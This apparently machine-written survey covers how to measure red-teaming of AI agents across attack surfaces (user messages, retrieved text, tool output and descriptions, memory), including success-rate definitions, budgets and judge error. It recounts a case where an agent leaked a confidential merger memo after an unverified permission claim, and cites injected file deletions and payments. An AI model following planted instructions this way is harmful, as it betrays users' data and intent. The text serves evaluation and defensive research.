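# Measuring how well red-teaming methods hold up across attack surfaces

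## Red-teaming methods, attack surfaces and success rates

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The term was already used in computer security, where red teams probe a system for weaknesses and blue teams defend it. For a long time, AI red teaming mainly produced descriptions of problems that developers could try to fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from such findings towards numbers, especially the share of attacks that succeed. People now use these numbers to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method is better than another.

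A red-teaming method that breaks a system through its chat window may fail when the attacker can only plant text in a document that the system will later read. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to test each one through several channels and measure how much its results vary.

A red-teaming method is a procedure, human or automated, that produces attacks on an AI system to find its failures. Human methods include the competitions that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends, in which people gather to attack real models and defences. Automated methods often use one language model to write attacks on another. The target is the AI system under attack, which includes the model and its prompts, tools and defences. An attack surface is a channel through which an attacker's content reaches the target. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) instead uses "attack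 surface" for the whole set of channels and calls each one an "entry point". Treating each channel as a separate surface is more convenient for comparing methods, because each channel then gets its own result.

### One attack from goal to verdict

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, describe an attack in enough detail to show every part of a measurement. The target was Clawith, an office platform where people work alongside agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on the results. One agent, Morty, served a group chat. Another, Meeseeks, held a confidential memo about a merger negotiation, and ordinary members of the chat could not contact Meeseeks.

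The attack goal is the specific undesired behaviour an attack is meant to produce, which here was Morty passing on any of three protected facts from the memo. The method was Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming service that used a language model to write its messages and adapted each one to the agent's last reply. The surface was the group chat, where Promptfoo posted as an ordinary member. Its query budget, the number of times a method may query the target for one attack goal, was five messages.

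A payload is the content that carries an attack. Promptfoo's first payload was a request for the facts, and Morty refused. Later payloads changed the justification, and Morty accepted the fourth payload's unverified claim that the requester had permission. After the fifth, Morty fetched all three facts from Meeseeks and posted them in the chat.

The judge is the person, model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Zhou and colleagues used a program that searched the message records and files for the protected values. It found all three, so the attack counted as a success. They kept this program separate from Promptfoo's own assessment because an agent can claim to have disclosed something when it hasn't.

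In the other trial, Promptfoo failed to make a coding agent called Letta Code reveal a secret access key within ten messages posted in an issue thread. The agent agreed to run some diagnostic checks, and the results gave Promptfoo a new pretext for asking, but no reply contained the key. The trial's success rule gave no credit for partial progress.

### The attack success rate

A single verdict says little about a method. The attack success rate (ASR) pools many of them. It is the share of attack goals judged achieved, under a stated budget and rule of success:

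ASR = attack goals judged achieved ÷ attack goals attempted

Suppose a method makes five attempts at each of ten attack goals, and 12 of the 50 attempts succeed, all on the same four goals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals achieved, 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Somebody who counted attempts instead would report 12 ÷ 50, or 24%, and might well call that the ASR too. For example, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate for a given behaviour as the percentage of test cases (individual attack inputs) that elicit it.

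The definition of success rate should include the number of attempts allowed, because it can change the rate substantially. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25 attempts.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, so a malicious program with a bug in it still qualifies. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates services such as email and payments, and its judges inspect the state of the simulated service afterwards, for instance to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. An agent's failed attempt to pay the attacker could count as a success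 under Mazeika and colleagues' rule but would not under DTap's. The budget and the success rule are two of several things that must match before success rates can be compared.

### Methods as rows, surfaces as columns

A table with one row per method and one column per surface lets readers compare methods across surfaces. Each cell gives the number of attack goals and the success rate for one method on one surface. The figures in this example are invented.

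| Method | User message | Retrieved text | Image | Tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 50 (4%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | not run | not run |
| B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Method A is a specialist, built for retrieved text and also tried here on one other surface, while Method B is a generalist that can run on many. Each column compares the methods on one surface, and each row shows how much a method's success rate varies across surfaces. A cell marked "not run" means the method was not tested on that surface, which is different from a success rate of zero. Method A, for example, may be unable to produce an image at all. The four-surface table in *MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) has many gaps of this kind.

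A chatbot that accepts only typed text has one obvious column. Agents have more, because they read from many places while they work:

- User message: what the person using the system types. The attacker is that person, or somebody posing as them.
- Retrieved text: documents or web pages that the system looks up in order to answer.
- Image: a picture that the system interprets, which may have instructions written in it.
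- Tool output: whatever comes back when the agent calls a program or an outside service, such as a calendar.
- Tool description: the text from which the agent learns what a tool does and how to call it.
- Memory: notes that the system keeps between steps or sessions, where a planted entry can lie unused for a long time.
- Messages from other agents: requests and results that agents pass to one another when they share a job.

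An attack through the user's message is direct. An attack that hides instructions in content the agent will meet while working for somebody else is usually called indirect prompt injection. The channels differ a good deal in what an attacker needs beforehand, and *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a systematisation of attacks on agents, lists these preconditions. Typing a message requires almost nothing. Poisoning a document index requires the ability to change the underlying collection, an attack on memory requires a memory that the attacker can write to, and an attack through other agents requires a message channel with weak sender checks.

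### Robust targets and robust methods

The word "robust" is ambiguous in this field because people use it to describe both targets and attack methods. A robust target resists attacks, while a robust method keeps succeeding when the task, model or attack surface changes. A high success rate therefore counts against the target's robustness but in favor of the method's. "Robustness was low on images" could mean either that attacks in images succeeded against the system or that the attack method stopped working there.

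*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two methods from research on jailbreaking, the attempt to get prohibited content out of a model, to indirect prompt injection against agents. TAP uses a language model to write and refine attacks, and requires only the target's responses. GCG alters a string of text step by step using the target's internal gradients, so it requires access to the model's weights. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP had a success rate of 45.2% and GCG 24.1%. On GPT-5, TAP's success rate was about 5%.

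GPT-5 resisted TAP far better than Qwen3-4B did. Attacks that Hofer and colleagues optimised over a set of tasks also worked on tasks and domains outside that set, but attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The experiment could not show whether attacks also transfer between attack surfaces, because all of them arrived as text planted in external content.

### Who needs the comparison

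Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to help teams choose a tool for testing their own agents. It has ten applications, 46 scenarios and connections to four red-teaming services. So far they have reported only the two Promptfoo trials, which used different applications and budgets, so there is no ranking of the services yet. Even with a full ranking, a team would want to look first at the results for surfaces that outsiders can reach in its own product, because the tool with the best overall record might perform poorly on them.

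A researcher instead needs to show that a new method improves on an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test in which the new method has a success rate of 0.65 and its competitor 0.40. Calling the new method superior implies that the gap would persist beyond the attacks in the test, and that success rate measures what "superior" ought to mean. When there are several attack surfaces, the claim must also specify where the method is superior, because a result on one surface doesn't establish superiority on the others.

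Defenders perhaps face the hardest version of the problem. When a test finds few or no successful attacks, they must decide whether the target is safe or the test was weak. CAISI tested an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on a sample of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The agent is long out of date, but the result shows that a low success rate can reflect weak attacks rather than a strong target.

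How much a failed attack should reassure a defender can be put as a small calculation, which comes from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let q₁ be the probability that a method succeeds if the target is of elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the risk is acceptable. When the method fails, the odds that the target is of elevated risk change by the factor

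(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so one failure cuts the odds to a ninth. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, one failure cuts them to two thirds. If both are 0.9, the factor is 1 and a failure leaves the odds unchanged. These values are hypothetical, but all three cases have the same q₁, which shows that a high success rate against weak systems is not enough to make a method a good test.

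Sometimes an attack fails only because the target never encounters it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, therefore records whether the agent reached the planted content. If the agent neither reached it nor gave a security warning, the trial counts as inconclusive. A low success rate is then evidence of a robust target only if the agent often reached the planted content.

### From one average to several surfaces

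Before HarmBench, it was almost impossible to compare methods across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, with little overlap in the methods tested. Even changing how many tokens (word fragments) the target generated before scoring could shift a success rate by up to 30%. For HarmBench, they fixed that number at 512, assembled 510 harmful behaviours, trained a classifier as the main judge, and ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences.

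They ranked attacks by average success rate across models, but also reported that every attack had a low rate on at least one model and that every model was weak against at least one attack. Their comparison was across models, not attack surfaces. Text attacks entered through the prompt, and although 110 of the behaviours came with images, the image attacks were listed separately. The only entry on both lists was the direct request, a baseline. With so little overlap, the comparison could hardly show how a method fared when it moved from text to images, though this gap was tolerable for chatbots.

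Chen and colleagues attacked agents through prompts, tools, skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) and the surrounding environment. Instructions planted in tools and skills succeeded consistently more often than those planted in the environment. The most vulnerable agent also depended on whether the attack was direct or indirect. Agents built with Google's ADK framework had the highest attack success rate under indirect attack, at 55.7%, while OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest under direct attack, at 59.6%.

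The success rate of a single method can vary even more than these differences between targets and channels suggest. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a suffix-search attack succeeded 79% of the time on poisoned text and 1% of the time on direct queries. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that success rate was the only universally comparable metric in use. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), which compares automated red-teaming set-ups under both direct and indirect attack, still uses it as the primary metric.

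The invented table shows the problems with summarizing a whole row by one average. Method A averages 42% over the first two columns and method B averages 39%, so A ranks higher even though it almost never succeeds through the user's message. B averages 52% over all four columns, but A has no four-column average to compare.

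## Choosing the attack surfaces to compare

The averages in the invented table depended on which columns it had. Researchers have to choose those columns before running any attacks, and there is no standard list. Benchmarks divide an agent's inputs in different ways, sometimes using the same word for different channels, and the division affects every figure calculated from the table.

### How published benchmarks divide an agent

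Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, tested seven agents that order food, help customers in shops and book travel. They define an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent "under a given access assumption", and they arrange their five surfaces by how much access the attacker has:

- With access only to exposed inputs, the attacker can write user instructions or alter the external environment, such as a product description.
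- With access to the agent's internal state, the attacker can also change its memory or the feedback from tools that don't interact with the outside environment.
- With control of the system, the attacker can rewrite the agent's codebase, which here means the instructions that govern it.

DTap instead divides attack surfaces into prompts, tools, skills and environment, according to where the attacker plants the content. Chen and colleagues count emails, calendar invitations and public reviews as environment.

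Risky-Bench and DTap both list a tool surface, but Risky-Bench means the output of certain tools, while DTap means the text that describes a tool. An agent usually reads an email by calling a mail tool, so a planted email arrives as tool output, yet DTap counts it as part of the environment. Shahriar and colleagues discuss poisoned tool descriptions under the heading of tool responses. Two success rates for "tool attacks" may therefore measure very different attacks.

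Dividing attack surfaces by access suits a defender who knows what outsiders can reach. Zheng and colleagues' results on food delivery show why the levels should be kept separate. Averaged over the seven agents, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time through user instructions and 11.1% through the environment. A reminder of the safety rules in the system prompt cut those rates to 4.6% and 4.4%, but attacks through tool feedback and the codebase still succeeded 45.3% and 43.4% of the time. An average over all five surfaces would be of little use to a company worried mainly about strangers on the internet, because three fifths of its weight would go to attackers who can already change the agent's memory, tool feedback or governing instructions.

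Some attacks use several surfaces at once. One DTap attack deletes a user's files using text planted in a skill, a tool description and an email. Counting it under all three would triple its weight, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the common combinations their own columns, which seems the cleanest solution. Against the agent built on OpenAI's framework with GPT-5.2, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 50.1% of the time, while those that combined tool descriptions with the environment succeeded 65.6% of the time.

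### What splitting a column does to the figures

Suppose method A succeeds on 20% of attack goals through the user's message and 80% through retrieved text, while method B succeeds on 60% and 50%, respectively. A researcher then splits retrieved text into three surfaces (web pages, PDFs and emails), although the target handles them in much the same way. A succeeds on 78%, 80% and 82% of goals through these surfaces, and B on 49%, 50% and 51%. Another researcher keeps retrieved text as one surface and splits the user's message into three, with equally small differences in each method's success rates.

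The coefficient of variation (CV) in this table is the standard deviation of A's success rates divided by their mean, so a higher value means more variation relative to the mean. All the figures are invented.

| Columns | A's mean | A's CV | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message and retrieved text | 50% | 0.60 | 55% |
| Retrieved text split into three | 65% | 0.40 | 52.5% |
| User message split into three | 35% | 0.74 | 57.5% |

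The methods and the target stayed the same. Splitting retrieved text put A ahead of B and made A look much steadier, because three of A's four columns now repeated its good result. Splitting the user's message had the opposite effect. A's highest and lowest rates moved by at most two points, so the problem is the weight the extra columns carry in the mean and standard deviation.

The way surfaces are grouped can also change the average of published figures. Chen and colleagues report success rates for the Google ADK agent of 48.2% through the prompt, 63.4% through tool descriptions, 83.3% through skills and 26.7% through the environment. The plain mean of the four is 55.4%. Tool descriptions and skills could be treated as one surface, since both are packaged text instructions for the agent. Averaging those two first lowers the overall mean to 49.4%.

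Two channels should probably have separate columns if an attacker needs different access to reach them, if the target processes them differently, or if a defence could block one but not the other. By that test, web pages and PDFs belong in the same column when one program converts both to text for the model, but not when the agent reads PDFs as images. In borderline cases, evaluators should calculate the result both ways and publish both.

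### A fixed list or a sample

If a team lists the four channels open to outsiders in its product and tests all four, its list of attack surfaces is fixed. It can draw conclusions only about those four channels, which is often all it needs.

To claim that a method works "across attack surfaces" in general, a researcher needs the tested surfaces to represent untested ones. The researcher must first define the wider set, for instance every channel through which outside content reaches a certain group of agents, and then select surfaces from it by a procedure that doesn't favour the easy ones. Statistical models can treat the selected surfaces as a sample, but four surfaces are still a sample of only four, however many attack goals each one has.

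Risky-Bench shows the difference within one benchmark. It has a fixed list of five surfaces, and Zheng and colleagues sampled 50 tasks for each surface in each of three domains, 750 in total. Drawing another thousand tasks would make each success rate more precise, but it would not help estimate the success rate on a sixth surface.

Many studies seem to test whichever attack surfaces are easiest to test. Shahriar and colleagues examined 86 papers on threats to agents, of which 74 described an attack that enters through an identifiable channel. Conversational input, meaning the user's query and the system prompt, accounted for 56.8% of the evaluated attacks. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in 5. A paper can count towards several channels. No paper included an attack on reflection output, which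 is the agent's assessment of its own work that becomes input to its next step.

Shahriar and colleagues think the concentration on conversational input "likely reflects methodological convenience", because researchers can test it without building tools, persistent memory or a group of agents. This is their interpretation, as they didn't ask the researchers why they chose it. Habits from chatbot research may also contribute, since many of these attacks are jailbreaks that predate agents. Either way, the surfaces tested are not a random sample.

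Generalising from the chat window to agents as a whole could overstate the danger on some attack surfaces and understate it on others, and it is hard to guess which. In the food-delivery results, attacks through the environment succeeded less often than attacks through user instructions, so chat-window results would have overstated the danger from the environment. They would have understated the danger from tool feedback, where two of the seven agents had success rates above 80% in all three domains.

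### One payload everywhere, or the best attack for each surface

After choosing the attack surfaces, the researcher must decide what to send through them. One option is to use the same payload on every surface. If the target, task and success rule also stay the same, only the surface changes, so a difference in success rates shows the surface's effect on that payload.

The other option is to have each method generate a new attack for each surface. This measures the method at its best, which is usually the purpose of comparing methods. Reusing one fixed attack would test only a single text the method happened to produce. But if an adapted attack does better in an email than in an image, the reason could be the surface or that the method produced a better email.

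| Design | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical payload on every surface | Does the place where this text enters change its success rate? | How well an attack written for that place would do |
| Attack adapted to each surface | How well does this method do on each surface with a given budget? | Whether the surface or the text explains a difference |
| Several payloads, each tried on every surface | Does the effect of the surface depend on the payload? | How well a method does when it can adapt freely |

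The adapted design is fair only if every surface gets the same query budget and the method stays on its assigned surface. DTap's automated attacker can switch surfaces. If the target never sees a planted email, for example, the attacker may try a tool description instead. Switching makes sense when the aim is to find failures, but it makes the columns harder to compare, because the tool column may end up with the attack goals that proved difficult through email.

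Chen and colleagues' comparison falls between the two designs. Their attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against a surrogate, a stand-in agent such as one running GPT-5.1. They kept attacks that succeeded against the surrogate, selected the best by hand, and replayed them unchanged against the other agents. The attacks were therefore adapted to their surfaces but not to most of the agents they were tested on. Because of this selection, the surrogate's own success rate on the set should be close to 100% on every surface, and the filter would produce what looks like perfect consistency.

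Risky-Bench changes even more of the setup between surfaces. Zheng and colleagues used each of seven attack strategies only on the surfaces where it made sense, and wrote separate judge instructions for each surface. Their results show which parts of an agent were easiest to attack with those strategies, but not how much of the gap between memory and user instructions comes from the surface alone.

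### An experiment that moved one payload

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used the identical-payload design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task while exposed to planted instructions to do something else. AgentDojo has four task suites: banking, Slack, travel and workspace. Sakib and colleagues gave the agent a tool that the attacker controlled, and put the payload either at the end of the tool's output or at the end of its description. They kept the payload identical byte for byte, and used the same user task, attack goal, other tools and automatic check for success in both cases.

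They ran 13 models from six providers through all four suites, with 6,830 attempts in total. On average, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool output and 31.5% through tool descriptions, which makes the two surfaces look fairly similar. The individual models do not look similar at all. These are averages over the four suites:

| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
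| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted sharply in opposite directions. Pooling the two channels into a single "tool" column would give GPT-4.1 about 31% and Gemini-3-Flash about 42%, which doesn't reflect how either model did on either channel. GPT-5.4 is perhaps more worrying for a defender, because it resisted all 403 attacks through tool output, and a team that tested only that channel would have had every reason to think the model was safe.

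Thirteen models make 78 pairs. In 35 of them (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%), the model that looked safer on tool output looked less safe on tool descriptions. About half of the pairs would reverse if the two rankings were unrelated, so one ranking was of very little use for predicting the other. Travel had the fewest reversals, at 38.5% of pairs, and workspace the most, at 57.7%.

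A few extreme models account for only some of these reversals. Gemini-3-Flash is involved in 11 of the 35. Leaving it out and recounting from the success rates that Sakib and colleagues list for each model and suite gives 24 reversals among the remaining 66 pairs. Leaving out GPT-5.4 as well gives 19 among 55.

Sakib and colleagues also asked how much testing only tool output would understate each model's risk. In each suite, they took the higher of the two success rates and subtracted the rate for tool output. The mean gap was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Five of the 13 models had no gap because tool output was their weaker point in every suite. Gemini-3-Flash had a gap of 65.8 points and GPT-5.4 had one of 29.4. Without those two models, the mean falls to 2.1 points.

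The common claim that testing only one surface hides a great deal of risk was true of two models in this panel and mostly false of the rest. A tester could not have identified those two from their results on tool output. They were the only models against which fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded there, so the tester would probably have called them the safest.

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a tester could find a model's weaker surface in a new setting without attacking both surfaces there. For each model, they set one suite aside, used the other three to see which surface was more vulnerable, and then attacked that surface on the suite they had set aside. They chose correctly in 76.9% of the 52 cases. The average attack success rate was 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for always using tool output and 46.5% for always choosing the more vulnerable surface.

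The gain of 6.6 points appeared in all four suites, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 18.2, which includes zero. With only 13 models, a few can change the result substantially. The approach also failed when Sakib and colleagues tried to predict a model's weaker surface from other providers' models. The success rate dropped to 30.5%, which is worse than always attacking through tool output. The more useful finding for most testers is probably that trying both surfaces on just five pairs of tasks from the new setting worked about as well as having the three other suites, with a success rate of 44.1%.

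One defence, repeating the user's request to the agent, cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4% on three models in the banking suite, but the rate through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A second defence, a filter that withholds tools from the agent, stopped every attack on both surfaces but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

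These results all come from one family of payloads, which is the main reason for caution. The payload presents the attacker's goal as something to do before using the tool. That fits a tool description, which the agent reads beforehand, better than tool output, which arrives after the tool has run. A different payload might favour tool output. Wording also mattered, with variants of the payload succeeding between 21.7% and 58.3% of the time through tool descriptions on a subset of models. Sakib and colleagues say researchers would have to test several independent payloads through both surfaces before calling a model's weaker surface a stable trait.

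Their small replication outside AgentDojo is another reason to wait. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable through the same surface as before. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been far more vulnerable through tool output, was now more vulnerable through tool descriptions, by 75% to 25%. The replication had only 160 trials across four models, so this reversal may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that the results are stable.

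The study compares target models using only one attack, so its 44.9% figure does not estimate how often two red-teaming methods would swap ranks. Its way of testing can still be used to compare methods, but the choice of target matters. The payload appears to be specialized for tool output when tested against GPT-4.1 and for tool descriptions when tested against Gemini-3-Flash. A researcher who measured its variation across surfaces on only one of these models would have described the model at least as much as the attack. A comparison of methods therefore needs more than one target, for the same reason it needs more than one surface.

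### Surfaces on which a method cannot run

Researchers may mark a cell "not run" for two reasons. The attack may not be applicable, as when it targets memory and the agent has none, or they may have skipped the test to save money, in which case the method might have done well. The table should distinguish these two cases from each other and from a result of 0%.

Confusing an empty cell with a zero can change which method ranks higher. Suppose method C succeeds on 60% of goals on each of three surfaces and cannot run on the fourth, while method D succeeds on 50% on all four. Leaving out the empty cell gives C a mean of 60% and no variation. Counting it as zero gives C a mean of 45%, below D's 50%, and a coefficient of variation of 0.58.

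Either treatment can be right, depending on the question. A company that can buy only one tool might reasonably count the cell as zero, because the tool will find nothing on that surface. A researcher measuring how well C works where it applies should leave the cell out, compare C and D on the three surfaces they share, and say next to the result that C covers three surfaces of four. Evaluators should write the rule into the plan before the first attack runs, so that the results can't influence the choice, since C's developer would naturally prefer one rule and D's the other.

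The plan also needs a limit on how much a method can be adapted before it counts as a different method. For example, a text attack could run on the image surface if its words were printed in a picture, as in some of DTap's attacks. This fills the empty cell, but the result measures the original method together with the program that draws the picture, and a failure could come from either. If one method gets such help, its competitors should be offered the same.

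## Making success rates on different surfaces comparable

Suppose a method achieves 60% of its attack goals through the user's message and 30% through a planted email. A single difference in the test setup could produce this gap, even if email is no harder to attack. For example, the tester might have allowed fifty messages per goal but only one email, or used a language model to judge the chat replies and a program to search the outbox.

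These differences arise because each surface needs its own tooling. Sending another chat message takes seconds, while testing another planted email requires resetting the mailbox and rerunning the agent's whole task. Published tables have the same problem. MIRROR, for example, does not use the same success rule for all its surfaces.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of something nobody observes directly, namely the probability that an attack achieves its goal. That probability depends on the definition of success, the population of goals, the attacker's access and resources, and the rule for turning several attempts into one verdict. Two rates are comparable, they argue, if they meet two conditions:

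- Conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities.
- Measurement validity: each measured rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A trial that used three years for both drugs but missed many of the deaths in one group would be coherent but still invalid. More patients wouldn't fix either problem, just as adding attack goals to a badly designed table only makes the wrong number more precise.

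Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they optimised a suffix over 500 steps and took a single response.

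So 0.89 is roughly the success rate for the best of 392 responses, and 0.31 is the rate for a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using suffixes from different points in its search. The published figures alone do not show which method is stronger.

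In their other case, Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, had one. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, and counted a request as successful if any response succeeded, the rate was 0.83.

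Chu and colleagues' best jailbreak reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The 0.83 came from a different judge, so it isn't directly comparable with those figures, and repetition may not explain the whole rise from 0.31. Still, beating 0.31 in 50 tries is weak evidence for a method if plain repetition might do the same.

The 160 requests also had a validity problem, because many were not harmful and answering them was not a failure by the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether complying with the ten requests about political activities would break the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that one clearly would, seven were borderline and two clearly would not.

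Chu and colleagues also compared success rates between risk areas, although nobody had checked whether the requests in each area were equally difficult. The same mistake is easy to make with surfaces. If the email goals are all "forward this message" and the image goals are all "transfer money", a difference in success rates may come from the goals rather than the surfaces. Using the same goals on every surface rules this out.

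### How the query budget changes the variation

If each attempt has probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In a hypothetical example, a method succeeds in 5% of attempts on one surface, 20% on another and 50% on a third, and all goals on any one surface are equally difficult.

| Attempts per goal | Surface 1 | Surface 2 | Surface 3 | CV |
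|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% | 0.42 |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

(The CVs in this section use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of surfaces. Dividing by the number of surfaces, as in the earlier examples, would give 0.75 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom one.)

The method looks specialized with one attempt but almost perfectly consistent with 50. The top row suits an attacker who gets one chance before somebody notices, and the bottom row suits one who can keep trying. Comparing one method's CV at 50 attempts with another's at one attempt doesn't show that the first method is more consistent.

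Unequal budgets within a row are worse, because they can reverse the order of the surfaces. With fifty attempts on surface 1 and one on surface 3, the success rates would be 92% and 50%, although each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed on surface 3.

Allowing more attempts per goal doesn't always reduce the variation between surfaces. Suppose two surfaces both have a one-attempt success rate of 20%. On the first, every attempt has a 20% chance of success, whatever the goal. On the second, attempts always succeed for a fifth of the goals and never for the rest. Ten attempts per goal raise the success rate to 89% on the first surface but leave it at 20% on the second, so the coefficient of variation (CV) rises from 0 to 0.90.

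Chouldechova and colleagues found something like this in real data when they repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-response rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. With a small chance on each try, the chance of at least one success grows quickly over 49 tries.

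For this reason, evaluators shouldn't use the formula to convert a published rate from one budget to another. If each task in the CAISI agent tests had had a 57% chance of success on every independent attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%, but CAISI found a rate of 80%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, or attempts must have tended to fail together.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, Promptfoo's five messages to Morty formed one conversation, not five independent tries. An attacker who plants a document and waits may get no reply to learn from, so a budget of five means five separate documents. Even if a tester allows the same number of queries on both surfaces, the attacker benefits more from those in the chat. That advantage is arguably a real property of the surface, and the table should keep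 it, with a note that only one surface allowed feedback.

### What judge errors do to a row

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

Suppose a method really achieves 40 of 100 goals, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. It marks 36 of the 40 real successes and 18 of the 60 failures, so the tester reports 54%. In general:

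expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The judge's errors may differ between surfaces, perhaps because it reads chat replies well and struggles with long records of tool calls. This is what happens when the true rate is 40% everywhere:

| Surface | TPR | FPR | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 40% | 25% |

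The true CV is 0 and the reported one would be about 0.36. All of that variation comes from the judge.

A judge can also hide variation. If the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2 on every surface, true rates of 10% and 90% become 26% and 74%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The judge's errors multiply every gap between surfaces by TPR − FPR, here 0.6, so a gap of 80 points becomes 48. The CV falls from 1.13 to 0.68. False positives cause this fall because they keep every measured rate at or above the FPR. A judge that missed 40% of the real successes on every surface but had no false positives would multiply all the rates by 0.6 and leave the CV unchanged.

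Reporting the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The rates differ because the judge misses successes more often than it raises false alarms on the first system, and does the reverse on the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second.

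If evaluators know both error rates on a surface, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For surface 2 this gives (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 40%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from that surface, including some that the judge marked as failures. Small samples make the correction unreliable. If the labelled sample had put the FPR at 0.25 instead of 0.30, the corrected rate would have been about 45%.

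False positives also build up as the query budget grows. If an attack never works on a surface but the judge wrongly marks 2% of responses as successes, the reported rate is 2% with one attempt per goal and 64% with 50, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

### How unstable real judges are

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much a success rate depends on the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends a language model many kinds of attack and judges the replies, mostly with fixed rules such as searching for refusal phrases. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 replies. Then they had a second judge, the language model Grok-4.1 with general instructions, assess the same replies, so any difference in success rate could only come from the judge.

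The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

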